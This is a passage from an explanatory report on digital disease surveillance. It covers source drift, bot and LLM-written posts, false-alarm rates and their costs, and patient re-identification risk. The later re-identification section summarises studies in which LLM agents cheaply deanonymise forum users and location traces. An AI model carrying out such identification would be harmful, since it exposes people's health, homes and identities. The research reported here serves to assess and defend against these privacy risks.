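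The model found health-related posts throughout the period, though their share varied, as did the balance between personal experience and policy. The researchers conclude that Mastodon produces enough data for continuous monitoring, but they acknowledge that the results still need to be compared with case figures. The personal-experience category could include posts about a bad back or new glasses, so a rise in it would not necessarily mean more infection. The data also have gaps where collection stopped.

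A rough calculation suggests that such a network might be able to follow a national flu season, but that a city's share of the posts would be too small to use. Ninety million posts over 14 months is about 211,000 a day. If 0.15% of them reported flu, as on Twitter in Victoria during the flu season, there would be about 317 reports a day worldwide. A country that produced 5% of the posts would have about 111 reports a week, give or take 21 by chance.

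This fits the researchers' advice to focus on common diseases. They also point out that Twitter was not much larger than today's new networks when the early flu studies used it. The comparison is fair on size, but the early studies did compare their tweets with official figures.

### Changes that look like disease

A source can drift even if access to it stays the same. People invent new words for being ill, so a keyword list gradually misses more mentions of illness. Aiello and colleagues describe a flu model, based on visits to Wikipedia pages, that became outdated after about four months. Training it on a longer history did little to help. Outdated models can produce false spikes as well as a slow decline.

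Removing duplicate posts no longer catches every bot, because an LLM can write a differently worded complaint of a sore throat for each of 500 fake accounts and add details such as a feverish toddler to some. A good classifier will accept these posts because they describe a current illness.

Suppose a platform normally has 300 genuine reports a week. If a network of accounts posts everyday complaints to seem human, it might add 90 false reports and raise the count by 30%. These false reports are dangerous when the network starts, stops or joins in with a news story, but they do less harm if it runs all year, because they become part of the baseline.

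NetLab found that neither Reddit's nor Bluesky's API has a dedicated label for AI-written content. Deleting everything that looks machine-written would be a mistake, since a sick person may ask a chatbot to tidy up or translate a post. The account is often a better clue than the text to whether a post is genuine. A team can check when the account was created, how often it posts and whether it ever replies to anyone. Chatbots could also reduce the number of genuine posts if people who once asked a forum about a rash now ask a chatbot.

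Hospital data have similar problems. Suppose ten hospitals each report 400 visits a week, 20 of them for fever. A children's hospital then joins the network, with 90 fevers among 300 visits. The weekly fever count rises from 200 to 290, and fever's share of visits from 5% to 6.7%. If the hospital later leaves, fever will seem to fall just as suddenly.

New record software can change the numbers at a hospital that has been reporting for years. If nurses used to type the complaint and now choose from a menu with "fever" near the top, more visits will count as fever. A new template that inserts "denies fever, cough or vomiting" into every note will also raise the fever count in any program that handles negation badly.

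Cuts to surveillance staff can distort the official figures that researchers use to check other sources. If a laboratory tests half as many patients, it will confirm roughly half as many cases, and a social-media index that correctly stayed level would appear to overestimate illness. Aiello and colleagues recommend retraining models regularly, but a model that retrains automatically on the laboratory's reduced figures will learn to underestimate illness. A smaller staff may also take longer to telephone a hospital whose records have stopped arriving.

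### How to spot a changed source

The most useful check is to monitor something the disease should not affect. For hospitals, this could be the number of sprained ankles, the number of blank complaints or the average note length. For social media, it could be the total number of posts or the number about an unrelated subject, such as cooking.

| Change | What an analyst might notice |
|---|---|
| A hospital joins | The total jumps on one date, but not at the other hospitals |
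| New record software | Injuries, blank fields or note lengths change at one hospital too |
| New slang | The keyword list misses more of the reports in a random sample of posts |
| Bots or AI-written posts | Many reports come from new accounts with little other activity |
| A change in ranking or access | The number of posts on unrelated subjects changes as well |

An analyst can put a number on the comparison:

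adjusted change = (fever now / fever before) / (injuries now / injuries before)

If fever visits rise from 50 to 80 and injury visits from 100 to 155, the adjusted change is 1.6 / 1.55, or about 1.03. Almost all of the apparent outbreak probably comes from a change in how many visits the hospital receives or records. This check can fail in a severe epidemic, when people with sprained ankles stay away from hospital. The injury count then falls, and the adjusted change overstates the rise in fever visits.

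Comparing only the hospitals that reported throughout both periods removes the effect of hospitals joining or leaving. The same method works for social-media accounts, although the users in a fixed group grow older and gradually stop posting. Those who remain can also change their habits.

To check the classifier, people need to label a fresh random sample of posts at regular intervals. With 200 flagged posts and a true precision of 80%, the estimate will usually be within 6 percentage points of the true value. That is close enough to detect a drop to 65%, but not a drop to 77%. The sample should also include posts that the keyword filter rejected, because posts with new slang will be among them.

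Planned changes are easier to handle if the old and new systems run side by side for a few weeks. If the old classifier counts 348 posts in a week and the new one counts 300 from the same data, the agency knows that the switch alone will look like a 14% fall in illness.

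## How often is the alarm false, and what does that cost?

An agency that watches hundreds of places and several groups of symptoms may test thousands of counts a day. With that many tests, even a strict threshold will often set off false alarms by chance, and someone has to check each alarm.

### How a count becomes an alarm

The simplest test compares today's count with a moving average, the mean of the past few days. An Italian system for migrant reception centres, which *An Early Warning System Based on Syndromic Surveillance* describes, used the previous seven days. So does C1, one of a family of formulas from the CDC. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, define it as follows:

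C1 = (today's count − mean of the previous seven days) / standard deviation of those seven days

A value above 3 raises an alarm. The table shows C1 applied to ten days of invented fever visits at one hospital, where an outbreak starts on day 8. The last row uses a different method, the cumulative sum.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
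| Fever visits | 18 | 22 | 20 | 17 | 23 | 21 | 19 | 25 | 28 | 31 |
| C1 | | | | | | | | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 21 |

The first seven days have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so on day 8 C1 is (25 − 20) / 2.16, or 2.3. By day 10 visits are 55% above normal, but C1 still raises no alarm because days 8 and 9 are now in the baseline and have raised its mean to 21.9 and its standard deviation to 3.8.

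A variant called C2 avoids this by leaving the two days before the current one out of the baseline. On day 10 it compares the count with days 1 to 7, and the result is (31 − 20) / 2.16 = 5.1, which is a clear alarm.

A cumulative sum adds up small excesses from day to day. Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, use this formula:

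today's sum = yesterday's sum + today's count − expected count − allowance, or 0 if the result is negative

With an expected count of 20, an allowance of 1 and an alarm threshold of 10, the method detects the invented outbreak on day 9. The allowance lets the running sum fall back to zero after an ordinary busy day. In principle, the method suits slow outbreaks, in which no single day looks unusual.

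Neither method looks for clusters across neighbouring areas. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* reports that New York's health department began running a daily scan for such clusters in November 2003. The software counts visits inside circles of many sizes on the map, over different numbers of days. Like the city's later MUSES system, it repeats the search on randomised data, typically 999 times. A cluster stronger than any in those 999 searches would appear by chance about once in 1,000 daily runs, or once every 2.7 years.

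On 28 November 2003, the scan found a cluster of fever and flu visits in the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan that was strong enough to be expected by chance only once in 2.7 years. Such visits had been rising gradually across the whole city for 12 days, so the cluster was probably not a separate outbreak. The department was running six of these scans a day, for three groups of symptoms mapped by hospital and by home address. If the scans were independent, a cluster this strong would appear by chance in one of them about twice a year.

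### Why most alarms are false

C1's threshold of 3 is less strict than it looks, because seven days are too few to estimate normal variation well. Even if the counts followed a bell curve and there was never an outbreak, C1 would pass 3 on about 1.5% of days.

Suppose an agency checks 10 syndromes in each of 200 areas every day, using a slightly better test with a false-positive rate of 1%, and that 20 real outbreaks occur in a year. The agency would run 2,000 tests and get 20 false alarms a day. The second column shows a stricter threshold.

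| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in a year | 7,300 | 730 |
| Outbreaks caught | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Total alarms | 7,316 | 742 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The stricter threshold makes each alarm seven times more likely to be true, but more than 98% of alarms are still false, and the agency misses eight outbreaks instead of four. The looser threshold catches four more outbreaks but produces about 1,640 extra false alarms for each one.

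These invented figures are close to what happened in England. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) covers 67,505 alarms from August 2013 to October 2015. Each day, the national service tested more than 12,000 series of counts from emergency departments, family doctors and telephone advice lines, and staff had about 100 alarms to assess. They considered about one alarm in 1,000 important enough to pass on to public health colleagues, and another six in 1,000 worth monitoring.

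Some of the other 99.3% reflected real increases in illness or injury. A hot weekend, for example, can cause a real rise in insect bites that nobody needs to act on. But staff have to do as much checking for an unimportant alarm as for a false one.

### Shanghai's pneumonia alarms

Shanghai has one of the largest AI systems for detecting a new disease in hospital records. It looks for unusual cases of pneumonia. 刘 reports that it uses more than 20 signs, such as several cases in one household or workplace, or a stay in a place with a known outbreak. It can link family members who went to different hospitals. When it finds a suspicious case, it notifies the doctor and the disease-control agency.

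Between October 2025 and September 2026, the system identified more than 220,000 cases of infectious pneumonia at over 400 medical institutions and flagged about 1,700 of them. Investigators ruled out pneumonia of unknown cause in all the flagged cases. 刘 says the absence of an outbreak is exactly what people hope for.

That is fair, but it tells us little about how well the system works. With no true alarms among 1,700, the statistical upper limit on its precision comes from asking how high the precision could be while still leaving a 5% chance of this result:

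(1 − precision)^1,700 = 0.05

The limit is 0.18%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of alarms. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of 14 September puts the number of flagged cases at just over 1,300, which would make the limit 0.23%. Either way, it is about 0.2%, the same as in the invented example with the looser threshold. The limit holds only if the alarms were independent and the investigators would have recognised a real event.

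A low figure was unavoidable, because even a perfect system has no true alarms to raise in a year without a new disease. Without a new disease, nobody knows how likely the system is to catch a real event. One success would not settle this, because a system that catches only 5% of events still has a 5% chance of catching the first one.

The workload looks manageable. The system flagged fewer than 1% of pneumonia cases, or about five a day in a city of some 25 million people. Staff normally had a first laboratory result within 24 hours and completed their initial checks in three days on average. At three days each, about 15 alarms would be open at any time.

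One alarm concerned three pneumonia patients who lived in the same residential compound in Jing'an District. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that investigators found no close contact or common exposure and dismissed the cluster in less than 24 hours.

Coincidences like this are common in a large city. At Shanghai's rate of pneumonia, a compound with 3,000 residents would have about one case every two weeks. Three or more cases would occur by chance in about 1.4% of weeks. If the whole city lived in such compounds, it would have more than 100 of these clusters a week. The system raises only about 35 alarms of all kinds a week, so it must already be filtering out many coincidences.

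刘 also reports that dealing with an alarm took an average of seven days in the system's 2024 trial phase, compared with 25 days for a bird-flu outbreak in 2013. This is a poor comparison, because controlling an outbreak usually takes longer than establishing that there isn't one.

Shanghai gets its records through China's national monitoring software. Sun Yang, deputy head of China's National Disease Control and Prevention Administration, told a press conference that the software had helped cut the average time from diagnosis to reporting from 5.2 hours to 3.7. Saving an hour and a half is useful for a disease that doctors can diagnose, such as measles. But it isn't evidence that the software would reveal a new disease sooner, because the time is measured from diagnosis.

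China.com.cn reports that China plans for hospitals to have real-time monitoring and automatic alarms for fever cases in outpatient and emergency departments by 2030. The extra monitoring will produce more false alarms unless the thresholds become stricter.

### What counts as a true alarm?

*Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, by Balter, Weiss and colleagues, reports 236 alarms for stomach illness from November 2001 to August 2004, 98 citywide and 138 for particular hospitals or postal areas. The citywide alarms reflected the yearly waves of norovirus and rotavirus, and probably a real increase in diarrhoea after the power cut of August 2003. The city's health department checked the alarms, and none of the 138 local ones led it to an outbreak.

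Some of the local alarms may have signalled real outbreaks. The department had written records of investigations for only 20 of the 236 alarms. Emergency doctors rarely test patients with diarrhoea or ask in detail what they ate, and the patients had usually gone home by the time an alarm went off.

The system also missed all 49 stomach-illness outbreaks that the department learned of in other ways. In 36 of them, few or no patients went to an emergency department, so no change to the software would have helped. In two others, many patients were visitors who left the city before they fell ill. Patients from the remaining 11 went to New York emergency departments, but some of those hospitals were not in the system. In other cases, the patients arrived over several days, or staff recorded a whole group as "school incident", which the software could not assign to a syndrome.

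These results are old, and coverage has improved since. A later review, *Early Detection and Monitoring of Gastrointestinal Infections Using Syndromic Surveillance*, is more positive about early detection, though 24% of its 29 studies were inconclusive.

Published precision depends heavily on what counts as a true alarm. *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance* reports that Yemen's warning system sent 2,075 alerts in 2013 and that staff verified 1,561 of them as true, a precision of 75%. Only six of the alerts, or 0.3%, were confirmed outbreaks. In 2017 the official precision rose to 95%, but the system detected only five outbreaks from 126,555 alerts.

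| System | A true alarm means | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| England, 2013–15 | Staff passed it on for possible public health action | 0.1% |
| New York, local alarms, 2001–04 | Staff linked it to an outbreak | 0 of 138 |
| Shanghai, 2025–26 | Pneumonia of unknown cause | 0 of about 1,700 |
| Yemen, 2013 | Staff verified the alert | 75% |
| Yemen, 2013 | Confirmed outbreak | 0.3% |

The November 2026 review *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* combined published figures and found a precision of 36% (confidence interval 14% to 66%). Precision in individual studies ranged from about 6%, for reports of Ebola in Sierra Leone, to 95%, for the Yemeni system. It was 25% for a Dutch system that used data from family doctors and emergency departments. The average is not much use to an agency planning a new system, because it mixes alerts about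 single patients with alarms about clusters. The review also relied on a single reviewer to select the studies and extract the data.

An early alarm can be false even when an outbreak follows it. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* describes an Italian emergency-department system whose two alarms for measles-like illness came 54 and 11 days before the first officially reported case. Measles takes roughly two weeks to pass from one person to the next. The 11-day warning is therefore plausible, but the 54-day one would require several rounds of infection that no doctor reported. It could instead have been a false alarm.

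### What a false alarm costs

Some false alarms take very little effort to resolve. 刘 (2026), in *在湖北疾控的“神经末梢”，AI正实时预警传染病*, describes a doctor in Hubei province who suspected dengue or chikungunya, two mosquito-borne infections, and reported the patient by scanning a QR code. Disease-control staff phoned the clinic and learned that the patient had no rash or joint pain and had not travelled. They later saw in the shared records that another hospital had diagnosed flu.

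Checking a cluster in New York took much more work. Staff looked at the patients' ages and complaints, then called the emergency departments. If they were still concerned, they asked for that morning's patient log, which most hospitals had to photocopy, black out by hand and fax.

After a citywide rise in vomiting and diarrhoea on 16–17 February 2004, the department sent 20 specimen kits to five clinics. The clinics returned ten, many of them unusable for at least some tests. Four children tested positive for norovirus, but the department did not receive the results until 24 March. By then, outbreaks elsewhere in the city had suggested that norovirus was circulating.

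Staff often lacked the information to start an investigation and waited to see whether the alarm continued the next day. Balter and colleagues point out that waiting gives up the speed that is supposed to justify the system. Staff may also stop taking alarms seriously. In the invented example with one true alarm in 457, an analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.8% of the time.

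An alarm causes much more work and disruption when an agency acts on it. In July 2026 a hospital in Hubei found chikungunya virus in one patient, which triggered the province's highest alert. Officials identified 1,007 people at risk, including the patient, then traced them and applied control measures. 刘 reports no further spread. If the laboratory result had been wrong, the other 1,006 people would have gone through this unnecessarily.

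False alarms can also cause fear and stigma, which are harder to measure than staff time. A restaurant may lose customers for months after a false report of food poisoning, because fewer people hear the correction than heard the report. A false alarm at a reception centre could strengthen the belief that migrants carry disease, even if the health agency withdrew it the next day.

An early alarm can also prevent disruption. In Hangzhou's Xiaoshan District, parents report their children's sick leave through an app, and the system warns a school when related illnesses build up. 刘 writes that schools used to notice outbreaks so late that they often had to cancel classes for three to five days, which is now rare. The district credits the system with about 6,000 fewer infections a year among its 260,000 pupils, but 刘 gives no comparison with a district without the system.

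### Weighing it against a missed outbreak

Suppose it costs £20 in staff time to check an alarm. In the example with the looser threshold, 7,316 checks would cost about £146,000, or £9,100 for each of the 16 outbreaks found. The four outbreaks that the stricter threshold misses would cost about £33,000 each in extra checks. That is cheap if early action stops an outbreak of measles or Legionnaires' disease.

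It is less attractive for norovirus because, as Balter and colleagues note, the department could do little except remind schools and nurseries about handwashing and ask sick children to stay at home.

The same calculation shows why an agency should not act on an unchecked alarm. If it closed a restaurant after every alarm, at a cost of £5,000 each time, it would spend about £2.3 million for each real outbreak. A low-precision alarm can justify a quick check of the records, as in the Maryland search for bird-flu exposure, but the agency should take a more expensive step only if staff find evidence there to justify it.

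Missing an outbreak can do serious harm. In 1993 the parasite *Cryptosporidium* contaminated Milwaukee's water supply. The health department found out from reports of widespread absence from work and school and a surge in sales of diarrhoea medicine. Balter and colleagues cite later studies suggesting that medicine sales, laboratory requests or emergency visits could have revealed such waterborne outbreaks weeks earlier. But those studies began with a known outbreak, and a health department would also need to know how often similar rises occur when the water is clean.

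### Cutting the number of false alarms

The most effective remedy is often a second source of data. Suppose the agency with 7,316 alarms acts only if pharmacy sales in the same area are also unusually high. If sales are high for 5% of its false alarms and 80% of its real ones, it will act on 365 false alarms and about 13 real ones, a precision of 3.4%. It will catch slightly more outbreaks than with the stricter threshold and have half as many alarms to check.

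This works only if the two sources give false alarms for different reasons. A news story about flu may send worried people to both the emergency department and the pharmacy. A match can also be a coincidence, as with the wastewater result near Seattle.

Another option is to wait for a second day's alarm before responding. If false alarms were independent across days, only 73 of the 7,300 would remain. But the cause of a false alarm often lasts more than a day, so the improvement would be smaller. Zou, Karr and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks*, describe this trade-off between false positives and delay as central to the problem.

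*Syndromic Surveillance* recommends a baseline that adjusts for the season, which removes alarms caused only by the usual winter rise in illness. In New York, 73 of the 98 citywide alarms came during the annual waves of norovirus and rotavirus. However, a new respiratory disease might go unnoticed in January because the baseline for coughs is already high then.

Ranking alarms lets staff start with the strongest and stop when they run out of time. Hubei uses four colours, from red down to blue, and New York's scan ranks clusters by how rarely chance would produce them. But a real outbreak can rank low. When 150 children at a New York school fell ill with vomiting and diarrhoea, 65 went to one emergency department, which was not in the surveillance system. The health department later obtained the hospital's records and ran its usual analysis. The school's postal area had six diarrhoea visits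 against an expected 0.2, but it ranked only 25th among the 138 local clusters by number of extra cases, so staff would probably have ignored it.

Analysing school-age children separately would have given a stronger signal. However, separate analyses for four age groups and three combinations of symptoms would have added 296 alarms a year to the existing total of about 86.

England relies on human review in two stages. An analyst first scores each alarm on four points:

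- the size of the excess;
- whether the alarm is a repeat;
- whether other data sources show the same rise;
- whether it goes against the national trend.

If the total is high enough, a consultant epidemiologist usually checks whether the rise is unusual for the season, concentrated in one place or age group, or accompanied by more severe illness. The size of the excess and agreement between sources were the most informative of the first four points, while the national trend was of almost no use to staff.

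Lake and colleagues trained several classifiers to predict the final decision from these scores and other details of the alarm. The best one correctly identified only 51.5% of the alarms that staff had passed on, but 82.6% when the researchers combined these with the alarms that staff had chosen to monitor. An agency that let the software dismiss alarms on its own would therefore lose about one in six of those its staff thought worth following. Because the classifier learned from staff decisions, it would also repeat any mistakes they made. Lake and colleagues suggest using it to support staff.

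### Testing with invented outbreaks

Real outbreaks are too rare to test an alarm properly, so researchers add simulated cases to ordinary records and check whether the software detects them. Mathes and colleagues did this with two years of New York emergency visits at a time. They set every method to give a false alarm on 5% of days without an outbreak. The table shows how many simulated one-day outbreaks each of three methods detected.

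| Method | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters, a forecast that adjusts for trend and season | 30% | 65% | 95% |
| C2, modified | 20% | 55% | 75% |
| Cumulative sum | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The cumulative sum also did badly on slower outbreaks, detecting only 15% of the large ones that spread from person to person. The method should suit gradual rises, so this is disappointing, but it may reflect the settings used. Mathes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a cumulative sum did better than C2 in several scenarios.

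They also report that Holt-Winters detected 19% of all simulated outbreaks. This is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which the method caught at least 27% of outbreaks of every type and size. The local scans clearly did worse, and the best of them found 3%.

Precision was below 7% for every method, partly because of how the researchers designed the test. Each set of records had one simulated outbreak in 730 days. A 5% false-positive rate gives about 36 false alarms over that time, so a method that raised one correct alarm would have a precision of about 3%. The researchers also counted alarms for real outbreaks in the original records as false.

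Noufaily and colleagues avoided that last problem by also simulating the ordinary records. They compared the method England uses for its daily data with another English method and the CDC formulas. Among the versions with a specificity above 90%, England's daily method was the most likely to detect an outbreak and typically detected it two to three days earlier. The other English method had higher specificity, so the better choice depends on how many false alarms the staff can handle.

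Shanghai could run a similar test by adding invented patients to a copy of its records. A household with unexplained pneumonia whose members went to two different hospitals would be a fairly easy case. Ten unrelated people who caught the same new virus on a train would be harder, since they would share neither an address nor a workplace. The test would show which of these cases the software flags, but not whether doctors would record enough detail about real patients for the software to work.

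## Can individuals be identified from the data?

The details that help investigators recognise an outbreak, such as a job on a poultry farm or a stay in a particular town, also help a stranger identify the patient. Deleting the name leaves these details in the data. Re-identification usually takes two steps. The stranger singles out one record, such as that of the only 71-year-old beekeeper with pneumonia, and then finds the patient's name in a newspaper or on a club's website. Some published re-identification rates cover only the first step.

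### From a quotation to an account

The easiest way to identify someone is to take a post quoted in a journal article and paste it into a search engine. Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018), in *Don't quote me*, examined articles from 2015 and 2016 about the content of tweets. They found that 72% of the articles quoted at least one tweet, and that searching for the quoted text led to its author 84% of the time. In 21% of the articles, the researchers had printed a username, which made a search unnecessary.

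This is less common in Twitter health research as a whole. *Ethical and Methodological Considerations of Twitter Data for Public Health Research* reports direct quotations or identifying details in 17% of 367 papers. Ayers and colleagues selected articles with words such as "coded" or "content" in the title or abstract, and those are probably the most likely to discuss individual posts. Few teams that quote posts seem to take precautions. According to *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data*, 52 health studies quoted posts word for word, and only 17 of them described any steps to hide the users' identities.

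A health agency that publishes weekly counts does not need to quote anyone, but it may still store the posts. Someone can trace each post to an account, and there find years of the person's other posts, friends and photographs. A leaked database with one post per person could therefore expose much more about them than the posts it stores.

### A few places and times

A list of where somebody was, and when, can be enough to identify them. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, studied three months of phone records from a million people. The records placed each person within about a square kilometre and an hour. The researchers estimate, by extrapolation, that four such points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The lowest figure they could prove is 22% with four points and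 87% with five.

Geotagged posts once supplied points like these. In *Please Forget Where I Was Last Summer*, Drakonakis, Ilia and colleagues (2019) grouped users' tweets by address and checked when each group was posted. Home was usually the place where someone tweeted at all hours of the weekend. The method found the home of 92.5% of the 2,047 test users and the workplace of 55.6%. The researchers also found that 71% of users had tweeted from or near a place connected with health, religion, or sex and nightlife. For example, a tweet's coordinates could place a user at an abortion clinic when the text mentioned only a doctor.

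Many of these users had not chosen to share their exact location. Older versions of the Twitter app attached exact coordinates to tweets that the user had tagged only with a city. Anyone who kept an old collection of tweets still has those coordinates.

Hospital records also show where a person was and when. Zhang and colleagues kept a code for each patient in the Wuhan records to remove duplicates. If such a code links all of a person's visits, an employer who knew the dates of four medical appointments might be able to identify the patient and read about the other visits. We can't infer from the phone figures how often this would work.

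### A note with no name on it

Hospital discharge records from Washington State had no names or addresses, but they gave the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending doctor. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records. Most patients never appear in the news, so the rate for ordinary visits would be much lower, but the first patients in an outbreak are more likely to be in the news.

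For an ordinary note the risk does seem to be low. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, took 222,949 notes from a New York hospital and removed the identifiers with a standard program. They trained a small language model to guess six facts from what remained:

- the patient's sex;
- the borough;
- whether the area was rich or poor;
- the type of insurance;
- the year of the note;
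- the month of the note.

They used the guesses to narrow down the list of patients, then picked one at random from those left. At best, this gave a 0.34% chance of finding the right person, or about one in 300, compared with 0.0091% for always guessing the most common answers.

The test assumed that the attacker had a complete list of the hospital's patients, which few outsiders would have. But the attacker did not use the story in the note or a web search, and either could identify the beekeeper at once. A few patients may therefore be very easy to find even if the average is one in 300.

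A diagnosis gives a slight clue to where someone lives. The model scored 0.59 when guessing the borough from the diagnosis alone, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.78 with the full note after identifiers were removed and 0.83 with the original note, so removing them lowered the score by only 0.05.

### How well software removes identifiers

Automatic tools now find most identifiers but rarely all of them. Palacios and colleagues tested eight LLMs on 100 notes from a children's cancer service. The notes contained 5,322 identifiers, mostly dates. The best model found 96.0% and missed 211, about two per note. TiDE, a purpose-built tool, found 75.9%, but the test put it at a disadvantage. It normally uses a list of each patient's real details, which the researchers withheld so that TiDE and the LLMs would have the same information.

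Of the 211 misses, 61 involved local knowledge, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. When the researchers described these kinds of identifier in the instructions, the model found 48 of the 61. The people who prepared the answer key also missed some identifiers. The LLMs removed 414 items that were not in the key, and an expert who checked 49 of them agreed with every removal.

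Finding more identifiers usually means deleting more ordinary text. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) combined an LLM with older methods and found all but 10 of the 889 identifiers (98.9%) in a set of nursing notes. But only about 54% of the passages removed were identifiers according to the answer key. On discharge summaries with invented identifiers, the same combination found 95.3%, missing nearly three per summary. When Burkin had the LLM check its findings to reduce unnecessary deletions, it rejected about a quarter of the genuine identifiers.

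A tool that works in one hospital can fail in another. Burkin cites a model that was trained on a different collection of notes and found only 39% of the names in these nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%.

Even if every name and date were removed, an unusual detail such as beekeeping could still help identify a patient. But a program that deleted unusual jobs to protect patients would also have deleted most of the information that the Maryland search for bird-flu exposures was designed to find.

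### Dots on a map

A map can expose people who have never posted anything. *An unsupervised classification method for inferring original case locations* describes a test with 550 hypothetical patients, each shown as a dot on a map of Boston. The researchers recovered the exact addresses of 26% of the patients from a low-resolution image and 79% from a print-quality image. *Spatial confidentiality and GIS* reports the same exercise with a published map of deaths from Hurricane Katrina, where many of the dots led to an actual address or one very close to it.

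Counts by area are safer to publish than individual posts or notes, at least when the areas are large. If a table shows one case of hepatitis A in a village, in a woman over 80, her neighbours may be able to identify her.

### Illness that nobody mentioned

People's posts may hint at illnesses they never mention. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* compared the Facebook posts of 999 consenting patients with their medical records. Predictions that used the language of the posts were better than those based on demographic details alone for 18 of 21 disease groups, and they worked particularly well for diabetes and mental illness.

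*Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits* describes a model that only weakly distinguished the month before an emergency visit from other months. Given one month of each kind, it would pick the right one 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An insurer that relied on such a model would misjudge many of its customers and could penalize them for illnesses they did not have.

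Coded language offers only partial cover, since LLMs can often work out unfamiliar slang, as Carpenter and colleagues found.

Surveillance software also creates new health information. The Weibo classifier, for example, labelled thousands of posts as reports of flu-like illness. Few people would mind others knowing they had flu, but the same method applied to HIV or miscarriage would produce a list of accounts, some included by mistake, that could seriously harm people if it leaked.

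### What language models have changed

Identifying someone from scattered clues used to take a skilled person hours. An LLM agent, a program that searches the web and selects its own searches automatically, can now do it for a few dollars.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, chose users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the names and links, and asked an AI agent to identify each person. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used synthetic interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They also tried to identify the speakers in real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had released without names. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, gave agents simulated phone-location records built around the real home and work addresses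 of Swiss volunteers.

| Test | Correctly named | Why the rate might not apply elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News profiles (Lermen and colleagues) | 67% | These users had made no attempt to hide |
| 822 synthetic interviews (Wen and Li) | 48% for the best model | Everyone had public web pages about themselves |
| 1,250 real interviews (Wen and Li) | 3.4% | With no answer key, the figure includes only matches the researchers could verify |
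| 43 volunteers' movements (Thees and colleagues) | 42% | The agents had precise locations and could search public registers |

The Hacker News agent cost $1 to $4 per person, and the Swiss one averaged $2.24 and 17 minutes. The agents seldom named the wrong person. The Hacker News agent did so 25 times, against 226 correct answers, and the Swiss one once in 19. Thees and colleagues mention an earlier study, from 2007, that tried to identify 172 drivers using a telephone directory and named about 5% of them.

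Lermen and colleagues also compared LLMs with older software for matching accounts. When they set the threshold so that 99% of matches were right, the LLM method linked 45.1% of LinkedIn profiles to the correct Hacker News account, and the older method linked 0.1%. In a harder test, which split each person's film discussions on Reddit into two halves, the LLM method matched only 2.8% of users. People who wrote more were much easier to match. When the threshold was loosened so that 90% of matches were right, the method matched 3.1% of users whose two halves had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

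LLMs are also good at guessing personal traits. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, inferred age and sex from the Reddit histories of 208 real users and were right 84.6% of the time. The posts the program cited as evidence typically made up only about 3% of a user's history. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, describe how a delivery screenshot, a favourite snack shop and a station on the way home can together reveal where someone lives, though each seems harmless alone. Such traits narrow the search for a user's identity. Lermen and colleagues cite a well-known estimate that postcode, date of birth and sex together identify 87% of Americans.

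Most outbreak datasets contain only one or two posts per person, too few for these methods to work well. But if an attacker can trace one of those posts to its account, they can apply the methods to the account's whole history.

### Harm to a person and harm to a place

An employer might pass over an applicant who seems to be ill often, or an insurer might raise a premium. A family might learn about an infection that one of them had kept private. Someone without legal immigration status might fear that a hospital visit will reach the authorities. Notes can also expose people who were never patients, such as the man's mother, whose TB is mentioned in the invented triage note.

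The exposures are well documented. Besides the Washington patients and the Katrina addresses, Jiang and colleagues mention a researcher who used public records to pick out the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts from a dataset without names. But these were demonstrations, and they do not show that anyone lost a job or an insurance policy. Drakonakis and colleagues present the use of location data by insurers, employers and repressive governments only as possible scenarios. On this evidence, harm to an individual from outbreak surveillance is a reasonable fear but not an established pattern. The lack of proven cases is only weak reassurance, because people refused a job or insurance seldom learn why.

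Even if nobody misuses the data, patients who fear being identified may leave out a symptom or stay away from the hospital, which is bad for them and makes the surveillance less accurate.

Data can harm a group even if no one in it is identified. If a health department marks a neighbourhood as the centre of an outbreak, customers may avoid its restaurants and employers may avoid its residents, most of whom are well. The map may also be wrong, since software assigns many posts to the wrong city and people in some neighbourhoods post more than people in others. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest a similar but less visible harm. If illness helps to predict a patient's borough, an insurer could also use the borough to predict illness and charge everyone there more without looking at a single patient's record.

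Removing names does not reduce this kind of harm. A health department can reduce it by publishing data for larger areas, by waiting until it has confirmed an outbreak, or by naming the contaminated product but not the neighbourhood where people bought it.

### What the usual protections leave open

Researchers can disguise usernames with a hash function, which always turns the same username into the same string of characters and can't be reversed. Someone could still hash a list of known usernames and look for matches, so researchers first add a secret value called a salt. Chen and colleagues salted and hashed the usernames in the Weibo study and published only totals. They used a separate server to store the keys that link the codes to accounts, so anyone who controls that server can recover the usernames.

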